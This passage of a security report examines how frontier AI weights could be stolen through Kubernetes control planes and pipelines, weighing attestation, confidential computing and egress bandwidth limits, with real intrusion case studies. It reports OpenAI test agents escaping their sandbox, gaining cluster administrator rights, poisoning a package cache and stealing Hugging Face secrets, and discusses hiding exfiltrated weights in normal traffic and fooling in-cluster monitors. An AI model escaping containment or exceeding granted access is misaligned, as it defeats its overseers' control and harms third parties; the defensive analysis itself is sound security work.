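Other companies use protected environments mainly to keep customers' prompts private. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which supports Apple Intelligence, does this for many consumers, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a study of confidential AI services. Apple's system runs on its own hardware, so other developers can't adopt it. According to Verma and Drean's *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), Tinfoil, a smaller company, runs every model it serves in a hardware enclave. A system that hides prompts from its operator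 has to solve many of the same problems as one that hides weights, but it may leave the weights unencrypted.

In April 2026, Asad and colleagues said that the measured image lists and customer signing keys in C8s protected only a small number of workloads, and that they were still working out how to update keys without disrupting running pods.

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, for developers who want to run proprietary models on their customers' machines. Kubernetes schedules the pods as usual, and each protected pod runs in a small confidential virtual machine. The model arrives encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only after verifying the hardware, the software in the virtual machine, the runtime policy and the state of the GPU. The design builds on Confidential Containers, which requires no changes to the applications, according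 to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*.

The division of work in NVIDIA's *Deployment Pattern* shows how the second view could look in practice. There, the model's developer supplies the signed image, the encrypted weights and the rules for releasing the key, while the platform operator supplies the cluster, the nodes and access to the registry. The operator can therefore run every part of Kubernetes without being able to decrypt the model. NVIDIA also specifies that, by default, whoever controls key release should not administer Kubernetes or the nodes.

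This separation is easier between two companies than inside one, because a customer and a model developer already have different staff, accounts and interests. An AI company that runs its own cluster has to create the same separation between its teams, and a shared login service or a common administrator could undo it.

NVIDIA's document describes a design, not a finished product. It says it is not an installation guide and leaves version numbers, policy examples and failure tests to a later document. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a validated version based on Red Hat software and says other Kubernetes systems could fill the same role if they enforce the same policy and produce the same evidence.

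The trusted loader has the least public evidence behind it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was building a system based on the design but that it was too early to predict the outcome. *OpenPcc* notes that Anthropic had published neither code nor binaries for the system. Most working examples protect prompts or smaller models, so they don't show how well the approach works for the weights of the largest models.

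### What the protection costs

Johnson and colleagues compared ordinary containers with containers in a confidential virtual machine, then added Parma's execution policy. The policy made very little difference.

| Test | Slowdown from the confidential virtual machine | Further slowdown from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC2017, a set of general computing tasks | 13% | Less than 1% |
| Redis, a database held in memory | 18% | 1% |
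| NVIDIA's Triton inference server | 26% | 1% |

Most of the slowdown came from memory access, because the processor has to check more often that a piece of memory belongs to the virtual machine. One SPEC2017 task that reads and writes a lot of data on disk ran 38% slower. In the Triton test, a helper container obtained the key after attestation and opened an encrypted model file, much as a company would with its weights. However, the test machine was a server with a 32-core AMD processor, and the paper mentions no GPU, so the 26% figure is a poor guide to the slowdown from serving a large model on accelerators.

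Later tests with GPUs suggest a smaller slowdown. *OpenPcc* ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on an H100. Its own security steps added less than 10% to the GPU's processing time per request, but this excludes any slowdown from the confidential hardware. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its newer Blackwell Ultra hardware and reported "minimal" effects on throughput and time per output token. NVIDIA sells the hardware, so this result needs independent confirmation. The company also says that confidential mode makes GPU operations slower to launch, and that newer inference software reduces this delay by replaying recorded sequences of operations.

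Independent evidence was scarce until recently. When Verma and Drean looked for public measurements of confidential computing in 2026, almost all the ones they found used a single GPU from NVIDIA's older Hopper generation, and only one paper analysed several GPUs. Their company incurs the overhead of confidential computing on every token it serves, and they published what they believed were the first public benchmarks on the newer Blackwell generation.

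NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* excludes inference across several machines on platforms that don't support it in confidential mode. This is a more serious limit than losing a few per cent of speed, because the largest models may need more than one machine. The document gives no general performance figures and tells companies to measure their own systems, including how long it takes to release the key and decrypt the model. These delays matter most after a failure, when many servers may have to load the weights at once.

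The new security services can also cause outages. If the certificate service in C8s fails, running pods continue until their certificates expire, but new pods can't join. These certificates last hours rather than days, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. If all copies of the service fail at once, its signing key is lost, and the operator has to verify a new installation by hand before pods can get certificates again.

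Finding faults also becomes harder. Protected environments disable debugging features because anyone who could inspect the program's memory could read the weights. An engineer who would normally open a shell on the node may have to rely on logs or reproduce the problem on a machine without real weights.

These restrictions would probably do the most harm on research clusters, where reviews already slow experiments. With a signed list, every new image would need approval before it could load unreleased weights. The trusted loader would let researchers freely change the code around the model, but not the programs that run on the accelerator, which are often what they are trying to improve.

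## The third view: assume a breach and limit what can leave

A machine that refuses unapproved software can still run approved software with a flaw in it, and AI companies have a lot of code to check. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the codebases of leading AI developers can run to billions of lines. The cluster manager, the pipeline and the inference server also change constantly, so even a careful audit is soon out of date. People who hold the third view expect an attacker to reach readable weights sooner or later, and they rely on the size of the weights to slow the theft.

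*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) works this idea out in detail. Emails and source code are small enough to leave a network almost unnoticed, but the weights of a large model are among the biggest files a company owns. If the outgoing connection is slow enough, copying them takes weeks, which gives the company time to notice and cut the connection. The limit also works whichever component failed because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

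In the release-bot example, all six steps would still succeed, and the attacker's program would have the decrypted weights. A bandwidth limit would affect only how fast the program could then send them out.

### How long the weights take to leave

A model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it at 100 megabits a second takes at least 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

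An attacker who can run code on the machines that hold the weights can compress them before sending them out. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the file size, usually with some loss of quality.

| Outgoing limit | 1 TB (8 bits per parameter) | 0.5 TB (4 bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
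| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compression can make a model's weights much faster to steal, so a company should set its limit on outgoing data according to the size of the smallest version still worth stealing.

Defenders have almost no time in the first two rows. In the last row, they have six weeks or more, but only if somebody is watching the connection and has the authority to shut it down.

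### What serving customers requires

An inference service has to send answers out, so its outbound limit can't be lower than the bandwidth those answers need. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, write that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of an inference provider's data centres each day. If one data centre sends out 500 GB of text a day, it averages 46 megabits a second and needs more in busy hours. A limit of 1 megabit a second would shut the service down, but with a limit of 46, an attacker who had the whole connection could take out a 1 TB model in two days.

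Greenblatt proposes compressing the text. The company trains a weaker model, whose theft would matter little, to imitate the strong one and places it outside the protected area. The weaker model predicts each token of the strong model's answer, and the protected side sends only the information needed to correct those predictions. An easily guessed token therefore requires sending almost no data. In a test on small open models, the method used less than one bit per token, compared with roughly 32 bits for plain text. Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits but thought the method unlikely to reach that without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

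At one bit per token, the 500 GB shrinks to about 16 GB a day, an average of 1.5 megabits a second, and stealing a 1 TB model would take at least 64 days. The test used older models with no randomness in their answers, so a commercial service might compress its text less well. But text can probably be compressed more than weights can, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues. That paper also suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker one, and the weaker one writes the full reply.

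Greenblatt also considered the more ambitious goal of sending out less data over a model's whole life than its weights contain. An attacker could then never steal the weights this way, however long they waited. In his example, a future model with 100 TB of weights writes a short book for every person on Earth. At 0.1 bits per token, all those books come to about 10 TB, a tenth of the weights.

The result depends heavily on model size. For a 1 TB model, the same books would take up ten times as much data as the weights. In a later note, Greenblatt called the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had moved towards smaller models, though it helps that users need to receive only a model's answer, not its reasoning. In the original post, Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that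 they would be a useful line of defence, but acknowledged not being a security expert. For a popular commercial model, the realistic aim seems to be to delay theft, and this has to be combined with detection.

### Anthropic's preliminary limits

In its ASL-3 report of May 2025, Anthropic said it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold its weights. It regarded most of its other new controls as established good practice but called this one more experimental.

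Anthropic said the work had forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed. It also described the limits as preparation for networks with no outside connection, in case those became necessary. The isolated inference environments that Anthropic announced plans for in September 2026 would be a move in that direction.

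The 2025 report does not specify the rate or what enforces it, so outsiders can't tell whether a theft would take an hour or a month. It also does not list bandwidth limits among the controls that Anthropic requires of outside partners who host its models, although a copy of the weights on a partner's machines is just as valuable to a thief.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more specific design. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from a task force that includes engineers from AI developers and data centre companies. The draft assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

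The design has two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds a network with no connection to the internet, where the company develops, trains and uses its models. Inside it are the weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and inference. The enclaves have these rules:

- Machines refuse all software by default and run only programs that the company has tested and signed.
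- Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave.
- Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to another enclave. Anything too large for the limit travels on encrypted physical media.

The allow list comes from the second view. Thiergart and colleagues add the bandwidth limit as a backstop that should hold even if the other defences fail and nobody detects the theft. They want this backstop because an attacker who controls the host computer might copy out the weights by chaining together operations that are each approved. Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

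The draft doesn't specify a bandwidth limit, which should be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker. It says the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and that otherwise a company needs other controls. To save bandwidth, the company can remove the model's reasoning from its answers, or have the model send out only an experiment plan that weaker models then carry out.

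These savings suit the draft's main use case, an AI company whose models do much of its research. Those models serve the company's own staff and programs, so they may send out far less data than a public chatbot. The single-facility rule could be a bigger problem, because training spread across several sites has to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues accept that carrying it on disks may make such training infeasible.

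The draft has little on orchestration and no control written specifically for schedulers, cluster managers or container registries. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, and later versions are supposed to map the many existing controls that SL5 also needs. The draft has a clearer rule for software updates, which requires new code to pass its tests and be signed before it enters an enclave. The limit applies to outgoing data, so even a large update can come in at full speed.

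The draft also says that systems that don't need direct access to the weights operate outside the enclaves. Read literally, this puts the scheduler, the build servers and the container registry outside, even though they choose or produce the software that runs inside. Security would then depend mostly on the signature check, and anyone who can get a program signed would have to be trusted as much as someone with access to the weights. A company could instead run a small control plane within each enclave, but that would add Kubernetes to a place that is supposed to contain as little software as possible. The draft does not settle which is better.

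### A limit that the control plane cannot change

The third view depends on enforcing the limit with something that the cluster's control plane cannot reconfigure. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the API server can raise the limit and then copy the weights.

| Where the company sets the limit | Who can change it | Does it survive a compromised control plane? |
|---|---|---|
| A network rule stored in Kubernetes | Anyone who controls the API server | No |
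| A firewall on the node | Anyone who can start a privileged pod there | No |
| A cloud provider's gateway | Administrators of the cloud account, and any pipeline that configures it | Only if the cluster and its pipeline have no rights over the gateway |
| A device on the only outgoing line, with settings changed by hand | People with physical access to it | Yes |

A practical test is whether someone with every password and key for the cluster could raise the limit remotely. Many companies would probably fail it, because they manage network equipment through the same repositories and pipelines as their other infrastructure. This is convenient and makes changes easier to review, but it gives the deployment pipeline control over the last barrier. Updates to the device's software raise the same problem.

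The alarm should also be independent of the cluster. If the system that measures outgoing traffic runs as a pod in the cluster, an attacker can stop it or feed it false numbers. The device that enforces the limit should count the traffic and report to people who don't administer the cluster.

This device is still a much smaller thing to protect than a control plane, because it has a single job, rarely needs to change, and doesn't have to handle containers, identities or signatures. A company will sometimes have a legitimate reason to exceed the limit, such as moving a new model to another site. The SL5 draft uses physical media for this and recommends that two people, including at least one cleared custodian, approve sensitive operations on weights. This process is slow, but an attacker can't carry it out remotely with a stolen deployment credential.

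### Slow theft through ordinary answers

A patient attacker could stay below the limit and hide pieces of the weights in normal traffic. In the data centre that sends out 500 GB a day, an attacker who added 5% to the traffic would need 40 days to remove 1 TB, and the increase might pass for ordinary variation. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* notes that the resource use of language models fluctuates a lot, which could hide such activity.

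The attacker could even avoid adding any traffic. A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagined leaking 128 bytes in every user session. Leaking a 0.64 TB model this way would take about 500 months with 10 million sessions a month, or about five months with a billion.

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a check for this kind of theft. Language models choose each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value, the seed. A separate server can run the same model with the same seed and check whether it produces the same answer. Small numerical differences between machines prevent a perfect match, and a careful attacker can hide some data in the remaining uncertainty. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data. Stealing a 1 TB model would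 then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

These results come from open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, so the check is still unproven on much larger ones. The company also has another machine to guard, because the checking server needs its own copy of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues therefore want that server to use separate hardware and software. If the ordinary control plane deployed the software on both servers, an attacker who compromised it could alter both, and their answers would still match.

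Some supporters of limits would add that a model that takes a year to steal is outdated by the time the thief has all of it. This is a good reply if the thief is a commercial rival, but a weaker one if the danger lies in what the model can do, because a model that could help someone build a weapon last year can still do so this year.

### Many exits at once

Limiting each server's outbound traffic gives little protection, because an attacker can use the control plane to run a program on all of them. Rinberg and colleagues describe 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, each server's share is 100 MB, which takes about 13 minutes to send at 1 megabit a second. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined outbound traffic of all the machines that hold the model.

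Even a limit on each site protects less as the number of sites grows. If ten data centres each allowed 1 megabit a second, an attacker using all of them could copy the model out in nine days. A company that serves one model from several cloud providers would have to divide a total allowance among them, and each provider would have to enforce its share.

The boundary must also be close to the weights. If it surrounds the whole company network, an attacker can move the weights at full speed to a less protected machine inside and look for another way out, such as a backup service. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* recommends physically separating the language model's servers from those that assemble the final output. A service that also sends images could then exclude that heavy traffic from the limit.

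Companies can easily overlook encrypted copies of the weights, which they may keep in ordinary cloud storage, assuming they are useless without the key. But a decryption key is only a few hundred bits long, so a bandwidth limit barely delays its theft. An attacker who steals the key and can download the encrypted file elsewhere never has to send the weights through the limited connection. To prevent this, the company must either put every encrypted copy behind the limit as well or keep the key in hardware from which it can't be extracted.

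### Using the model without moving it

An attacker who controls the cluster may not need to steal the weights. They can start their own copy of the inference server, without the usual monitoring, and use the model where it is. The bandwidth limit hardly interferes with this, because even at 1 megabit a second, uncompressed text the length of a short book can leave in about three seconds.

Greenblatt considers an attacker using the model on the company's own accelerators a serious problem, but much less bad than losing the weights, and expects that a company could make this hard to continue for long without detection. The company may notice the missing capacity, and it can switch the machines off, which it can't do with a stolen copy. However, if the model can break into other computers, a few days of unmonitored use might do great damage.

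## What recorded intrusions show about this route

The theft through release-bot is an invented example, but attackers have used similar permissions against real companies. In the recorded cases, they mostly wanted money, credentials or private data, not model weights. The cases still help show whether controlling a cluster or pipeline lets attackers access things they had no permission to read.

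### A cryptocurrency theft through Kubernetes

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the theft of several million dollars from a cryptocurrency company in 2025. Google attributes the theft, with moderate confidence, to UNC4899, its label for a hacking group that works for the North Korean state.

The attackers persuaded a developer to download a file by offering to collaborate on an open-source project. The developer copied the file from a personal device to a work computer and ran the code in it, which installed a backdoor disguised as the Kubernetes command-line tool. The attackers then entered the company's cloud environment, probably through the developer's logged-in sessions.

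Once in the cluster, they edited deployment configurations so that each new pod would download a backdoor as it started. They also altered the Kubernetes resources of the company's deployment pipeline so that it printed service account tokens into the logs. They obtained the token of a highly privileged pipeline account and used it to enter a privileged pod that managed the cluster's network. Google's analysis suggests that they reached the node's services from there, possibly without exploiting a flaw in the operating system.

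The attackers then moved to a workload that handled customer accounts and found database credentials in its environment variables. They used these credentials to reset the passwords and login codes of several valuable accounts and withdrew the money.

The attackers had no permission to read the database, but they controlled the system that ran a program with that permission. An image signature check would probably have missed the added command, so a rule requiring review of configuration, like Google's, would have been a better defence. Attackers who controlled the system that runs an inference server could exploit the server's access to model weights in the same way.

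Unit 42 describes a very similar theft. In mid-2025, a North Korean group it calls Slow Pisces took over a developer's workstation at a cryptocurrency exchange and used the developer's cloud session to enter the production cluster. The group stole the token of a privileged pipeline account, left a backdoor in a production pod and took millions of dollars. According to The Hacker News (2026), Slow Pisces is another name for UNC4899.

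The Unit 42 and Google accounts match on the year, the type of victim, the order of events and the size of the loss. They differ most clearly in how the attackers got the token. Unit 42 describes a new malicious pod that exposed it, while Google describes changes to the pipeline's resources. Neither account names the victim, so it isn't certain that they describe the same intrusion, but they probably do, and it is safer to count it once.

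Unit 42 links the same group to two other thefts in 2025. In February, the group stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, after taking cloud session tokens from a developer at a company that provided Bybit's wallet platform. It is also suspected of the May theft from BitoPro, a Taiwanese exchange, where the thieves pushed malicious scripts to a wallet server during a maintenance window so that their transfers would look routine. Unit 42's account of these thefts concerns cloud administration and doesn't mention Kubernetes. But in both, the attackers used stolen identities to change software that already had access to the funds.

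### A pipeline that could create an administrator

Another 2025 intrusion in Google Cloud's report went through a deployment pipeline without using Kubernetes. It began when attackers added malicious code to Nx, a popular set of JavaScript development tools. When an employee's code editor updated its Nx plugin, the malicious code stole the employee's token for GitHub, where the company kept its source code.

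A group that Google calls UNC6426 used this access to steal a GitHub service account's credentials from the company's pipelines. The company had followed a common recommendation to store no permanent cloud key in its pipeline and to have Amazon's cloud accept short-lived identity tokens from GitHub instead. The attackers requested access the same way, and Amazon gave them the pipeline's role.

That role could deploy CloudFormation stacks, which are groups of cloud resources that Amazon creates from a written description. The attackers submitted a description written only to create a role with full administrator rights. Less than 72 hours after the first token was stolen, they controlled the company's production cloud. They read files in its storage, decrypted application keys, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private repositories public.

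Release-bot's permission to create deployments also let it use an existing, more powerful account. This pipeline's permission was broader because it let the pipeline create such an account. If the company had kept model weights in the same cloud account, the attackers could presumably have copied them.

### The LiteLLM packages

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that programs use to send requests to many AI services. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the project's build pipeline and that the same attackers had compromised earlier.

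The malicious versions of LiteLLM searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and Kubernetes credentials. If they found a Kubernetes token, they tried to read the cluster's Secrets and start a privileged pod on every node. In an AI company's cluster, that would include the nodes that hold weights, even if LiteLLM ran on an unimportant node.

This last step needs a token with broad rights, which Kubernetes does not give to pods by default. Companies that had pinned an earlier version of the library did not download the malicious versions. The attack is therefore better evidence of what thieves now attempt than of how often they succeed.

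Security researchers attributed it to a group called TeamPCP. Unit 42 describes a worm from this group that checks whether it is running inside a Kubernetes cluster and, if so, installs a separate program to collect the cluster's credentials. Unit 42 also found suspicious activity, possibly theft of service account tokens, in 22% of the cloud environments it observed in 2025. The true share of thefts is probably lower, because the activity was not confirmed as theft and the company sells protection against such attacks.

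### Wiz's tests of two AI platforms in 2024

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, showed in 2024 that customers of AI platforms could reach the platforms' orchestration systems.

Wiz researchers submitted an ordinary training job to SAP AI Core, where businesses train and run models. They got past the network restrictions on the job's pod and found an old deployment service that accepted commands without a login. They used it to gain administrator rights over the cluster, which would have let them reach other customers' credentials and private AI files. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published its findings.

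The researchers uploaded a pickle model to Hugging Face, and it ran their code when the platform loaded it. From inside the pod where the code ran, they got the node's credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service and used them to gain more access to the cluster. In a separate test of the service that hosts customers' applications, they found they could overwrite other customers' images in a shared container registry.

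These were tests by researchers, who stopped once they had proved their point. They still show that combining a code-executing model file, a pod and a node credential worked on a real platform. Two years later, attackers took a similar path through another part of Hugging Face.

### From a Hugging Face worker to its clusters

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of its models with some safeguards turned off. Agents in these tests escaped to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test questions.

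The agents entered through datasets, which Hugging Face's servers process automatically. On July 11, a malicious dataset made a processing worker return files from its own pod, including credentials. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that a flaw in how dataset configurations were handled then let the agents run their own code in production pods.

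According to OpenAI, the agents went from one pod to several clusters in these steps:

1. An agent on a compromised worker used Kubernetes' token service and its access to the kubelet to enter a privileged workload. This gave it root access to the node.
2. Shortly before midnight, an agent used the worker's service account token to read a Secret belonging to the company's tool for managing access to its clusters.
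3. With that Secret, it listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and obtained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, although only to read its inventory.
4. Early on July 12, agents created a privileged pod in a connected cluster, with the host's file system attached, and another pod in a second connected cluster.
5. Other agents read Kubernetes Secrets from production and copied them to public locations, from which further agents downloaded them.

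All this took less than 13 hours from when the agents first ran code in a single worker pod. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, and also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging system.

Some of Hugging Face's controls limited the damage. One agent stole a node's credential and tried to use it to list more of the cluster and read its Secrets, but Kubernetes denied access, as node authorisation should. Another agent changed a private repository and opened a request to merge the change. Nobody merged it, so the change did not reach production, but opening the request had already started an automated job that ran the agent's code in the build system without a reviewer's approval.

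Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. Its later summary, which Schneier quotes, reported access to five datasets and to metadata about search queries. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

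Neither company's list of what the agents took includes model weights. This is weak evidence about whether the agents could have reached any, because they were looking for test answers. Most of the models Hugging Face hosts are also public, so there is no need to steal them.

### The attack on OpenAI's own cluster

In the same series of tests, agents also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This case is closer to the question because the target belonged to a leading AI developer. OpenAI describes the attack separately from the path to Hugging Face. The details come from OpenAI alone, because METR (2026) excluded this attack from its independent investigation of the agents' behaviour.

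The agents' main way out of their isolated environment was Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI used as an internal cache for software packages and container images. The cache was supposed to make the environment safer by letting agents install software without contacting the internet. But it also connected thousands of separate workloads to one shared service that could itself reach the internet.

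Beginning on July 9, an agent used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to place its own container image in the cache under a trusted image's name. If OpenAI's systems had then created or restarted a container using that name, they could have automatically run the agent's image. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the image. The agent had followed the registry attack described earlier up to the last step. Requesting the image by its digest would presumably have prevented the attack.

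On July 19, agents in one test used a recently published Linux flaw to escape from an Artifactory container and take over the node it ran on. In another test that day, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the cache and used it to forge an administrator's login to Artifactory.

The agents also reached OpenAI's managed Kubernetes service, where they gained full administrator rights and created a privileged pod with the host's file system attached. They obtained tokens for the systems that manage OpenAI's cloud secrets, cloud identities and the build pipeline for its test environment. They then created load balancers that may have exposed a limited part of that environment to the internet.

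A package cache had thus become a route to a cluster, a secrets service and a pipeline. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether any of the tokens could have opened storage that held weights. After the attack, it locked down the weights of the models involved, moved them to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. It also began to replace their encryption keys. The agents were trying to pass a test and might have had little reason to copy the weights, but a person with the same access could have wanted to.

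### How the victims found out

| Intrusion | Orchestration or deployment access | What the attackers reached | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency company, 2025 | Deployment changes and a pipeline account | Customer database and funds | Google does not say |
| UNC6426's victim, 2025 | A pipeline's cloud role | Stored files, keys and production systems | The company noticed after three days |
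| LiteLLM users, 2026 | Any Kubernetes token on the machine | Credentials | A bug in the malicious code that exhausted a user's memory |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Cluster credentials and new pods | Private data, code and Secrets | Automated analysis of security alerts |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Administrator rights on a cluster | Secrets, identity and pipeline tokens | An alert about unusual identity requests |

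Victims usually discover a theft of money because the money is missing. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a company depends much more on alerts of this kind to discover the theft.

Delays in detection matter when setting limits on outgoing data. UNC6426's victim took three days to notice the intrusion. In that time, a thief could copy a 1 TB model three times under a limit of 100 megabits a second, or about a third of it under a limit of 10 megabits a second.

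OpenAI's response was slower, although it had received earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Staff traced it to the agents but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, they found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the damaged installation offline, added new restrictions and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents found another way through the cache the next day, and OpenAI did not begin to contain them until July 20. In those 12 days, a 1 TB model could have been copied out even under a limit of 10 megabits a second.

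Hugging Face detected its intrusion within days, using a language model to sort real warnings from routine ones, but the agents had already moved through several clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, and added stricter admission controls to its clusters.

Some attackers go undetected for far longer. Google Cloud reports that a group with links to a China-sponsored actor placed a backdoor on VMware vCenter servers, which manage virtual machines much as a control plane manages containers. The group collected source code and went undetected for at least 18 months. An Iran-linked group used stolen remote-access credentials to keep access to another organisation for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of proprietary data.

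A terabyte, the size of the example model, averages about 0.13 megabits a second when spread evenly over two years. The theft may not have happened at a steady rate, but a patient thief could have stayed far below any bandwidth limit that a commercial inference service could accept.

### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights through an orchestration or deployment system. The latest reports on them are from August 2026. The best-known leak of a leading developer's weights, that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, was much simpler. Meta had given copies to approved researchers, and someone posted the files online.

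The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the route is safe. A developer may not know that someone has copied its weights, or may know and have no duty to announce it. A state that obtained them would have strong reason to keep quiet. On the other hand, thieves who want money can sell stolen cryptocurrency much more easily than a model that needs a rack of accelerators to run, so the number of thefts from exchanges is a poor guide to the number of attempts on weights.

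It is also hard to judge how common the route is. Attackers got in through an identity weakness, such as a stolen login, in 83% of the cloud incidents that Google's responders handled in the second half of 2025, and through compromised software packages in only 3%. But these figures cover only the first step, and an attacker with a stolen login may well then use the cluster or the pipeline, as UNC4899 did.

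The two victims were also less secure than a well-defended AI developer. The cryptocurrency company kept database passwords in environment variables, and UNC6426's victim gave its pipeline far more power than it needed. A company that followed the advice in the earlier sections would have stopped either attack sooner. OpenAI is harder to call careless, since it has a large security staff and had written about protecting its research clusters two years earlier. Its agents still obtained administrator rights over a cluster, starting from test containers that were supposed to have no internet access.

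None of the published accounts describes an attacker having to get past a node that refused unapproved software or a strict limit on outgoing data. The intrusions therefore support the claim that attackers can reach protected assets through ordinary orchestration systems, but they do not show whether these two defences, designed for attackers who have already taken over the cluster, would work.

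## Whether attestation removes the need for trust or moves it

A node that refuses unapproved software still depends on a person or system to decide which software to approve. Supporters of the first view, who would guard the control plane as strictly as the weights, argue that this approver now has the control plane's power. Supporters of the second view reply that fewer people or systems now hold that power, and that it is easier to monitor. The published designs for Parma and C8s are detailed enough to test both claims.

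### Who can still expose the weights

The table lists the parties a company still has to trust after it excludes the control plane in a design like Parma or C8s.

| Party | What it controls | What an attacker gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The processor, its firmware and the keys behind attestation reports | Valid reports for machines that run any software |
| Firm that houses the machines | Physical access to the hardware | A chance to attack the memory directly |
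| Developers of the measured system | The operating system, drivers and agent beside the weights | A hidden flaw on every node that runs the system |
| Author of the execution policy | Which containers and commands a node allows | Permission for a command that copies the weights |
| Signer of the approved-image list | Which images a node accepts | Approval for a malicious image |
| Build system and code reviewers | What those images contain | A malicious image that the signer approves in good faith |
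| Whoever sets the rules for key release | Which software receives the decryption key | The key |

An attestation report identifies the software on a machine but doesn't show that it is safe. Parma's protected virtual machine includes Linux and a set of standard libraries. Johnson and colleagues say much of this code serves no purpose in a machine that only runs containers, and suggest looking for ways to remove it. If an attacker finds a flaw in the remaining code, the machine's attestation report will still be valid.

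Asad and colleagues cite three physical attacks from 2024 and 2025 on current TEEs (BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail), but say C8s is not meant to stop such attacks. They trust the cloud provider not to tamper with the machines, although they distrust its virtualisation software.

It is less clear whether the cluster's operator has to be trusted. Asad and colleagues list operators with privileged access as untrusted, so that the weights stay safe even if the company running the cluster is careless. But somebody has to check the first attestation by hand when the cluster is installed. In C8s the operator does this and also signs the first list of approved images.

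The C8s paper gives two accounts of who controls the list after that. In one, the operator signs it, and the certificate service then signs the version that nodes use. In the other, only the build system has the signing key, so the operator can't forge a list. The paper doesn't reconcile them, although who could approve a malicious image depends on which account is correct.

If the operator signs the list, an attacker who takes over the control plane and then steals the operator's signing key can approve a program and schedule it on a node that holds weights. C8s adds a second barrier by releasing each key only to a particular combination of virtual machine and image. If the owner of the weights controls that rule separately, the attacker's program starts but doesn't receive the key.

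With node-level protection, however, the program may not need the key. C8s describes no check on a container's privileges, so the attacker could request enough privileges to read the decrypted weights in the inference server's memory.

A compromised build system is worse because it can defeat both barriers without a stolen key. The tampered image arrives as part of a normal release. The operator adds its digest to the list, and the owner of the weights updates the key rule to match. Both follow the procedure correctly, but the malicious program still receives the weights.

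The operator can later remove the image from the list. Its pods then lose access to the cluster's encrypted network when their certificates expire, which takes hours. That is a reasonable way to withdraw a faulty release, but it does not recover weights that the program has already sent out.

### Attacks on the build environment

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks of confidential inference into two groups. Systemic risks come from components the company relies on but did not make, such as a flaw in the processor or a stolen attestation key. The company can do little about these except install fixes quickly and, for models that need SL5, employ experts to look for unknown flaws. Introduced risks come from the company's own design and configuration. For example, engineers might leave a debugging mode available in the protected program or write a key-release rule that accepts too many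 requesters.

The build environment is one of the introduced risks, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it an especially attractive target. Code that an attacker adds there will run where the weights are decrypted. The attacker could start with a developer's workstation, a tool that the build server downloads, or the saved template from which a company creates its build servers. If the template contained malware when it was saved, every server made from it will contain that malware too.

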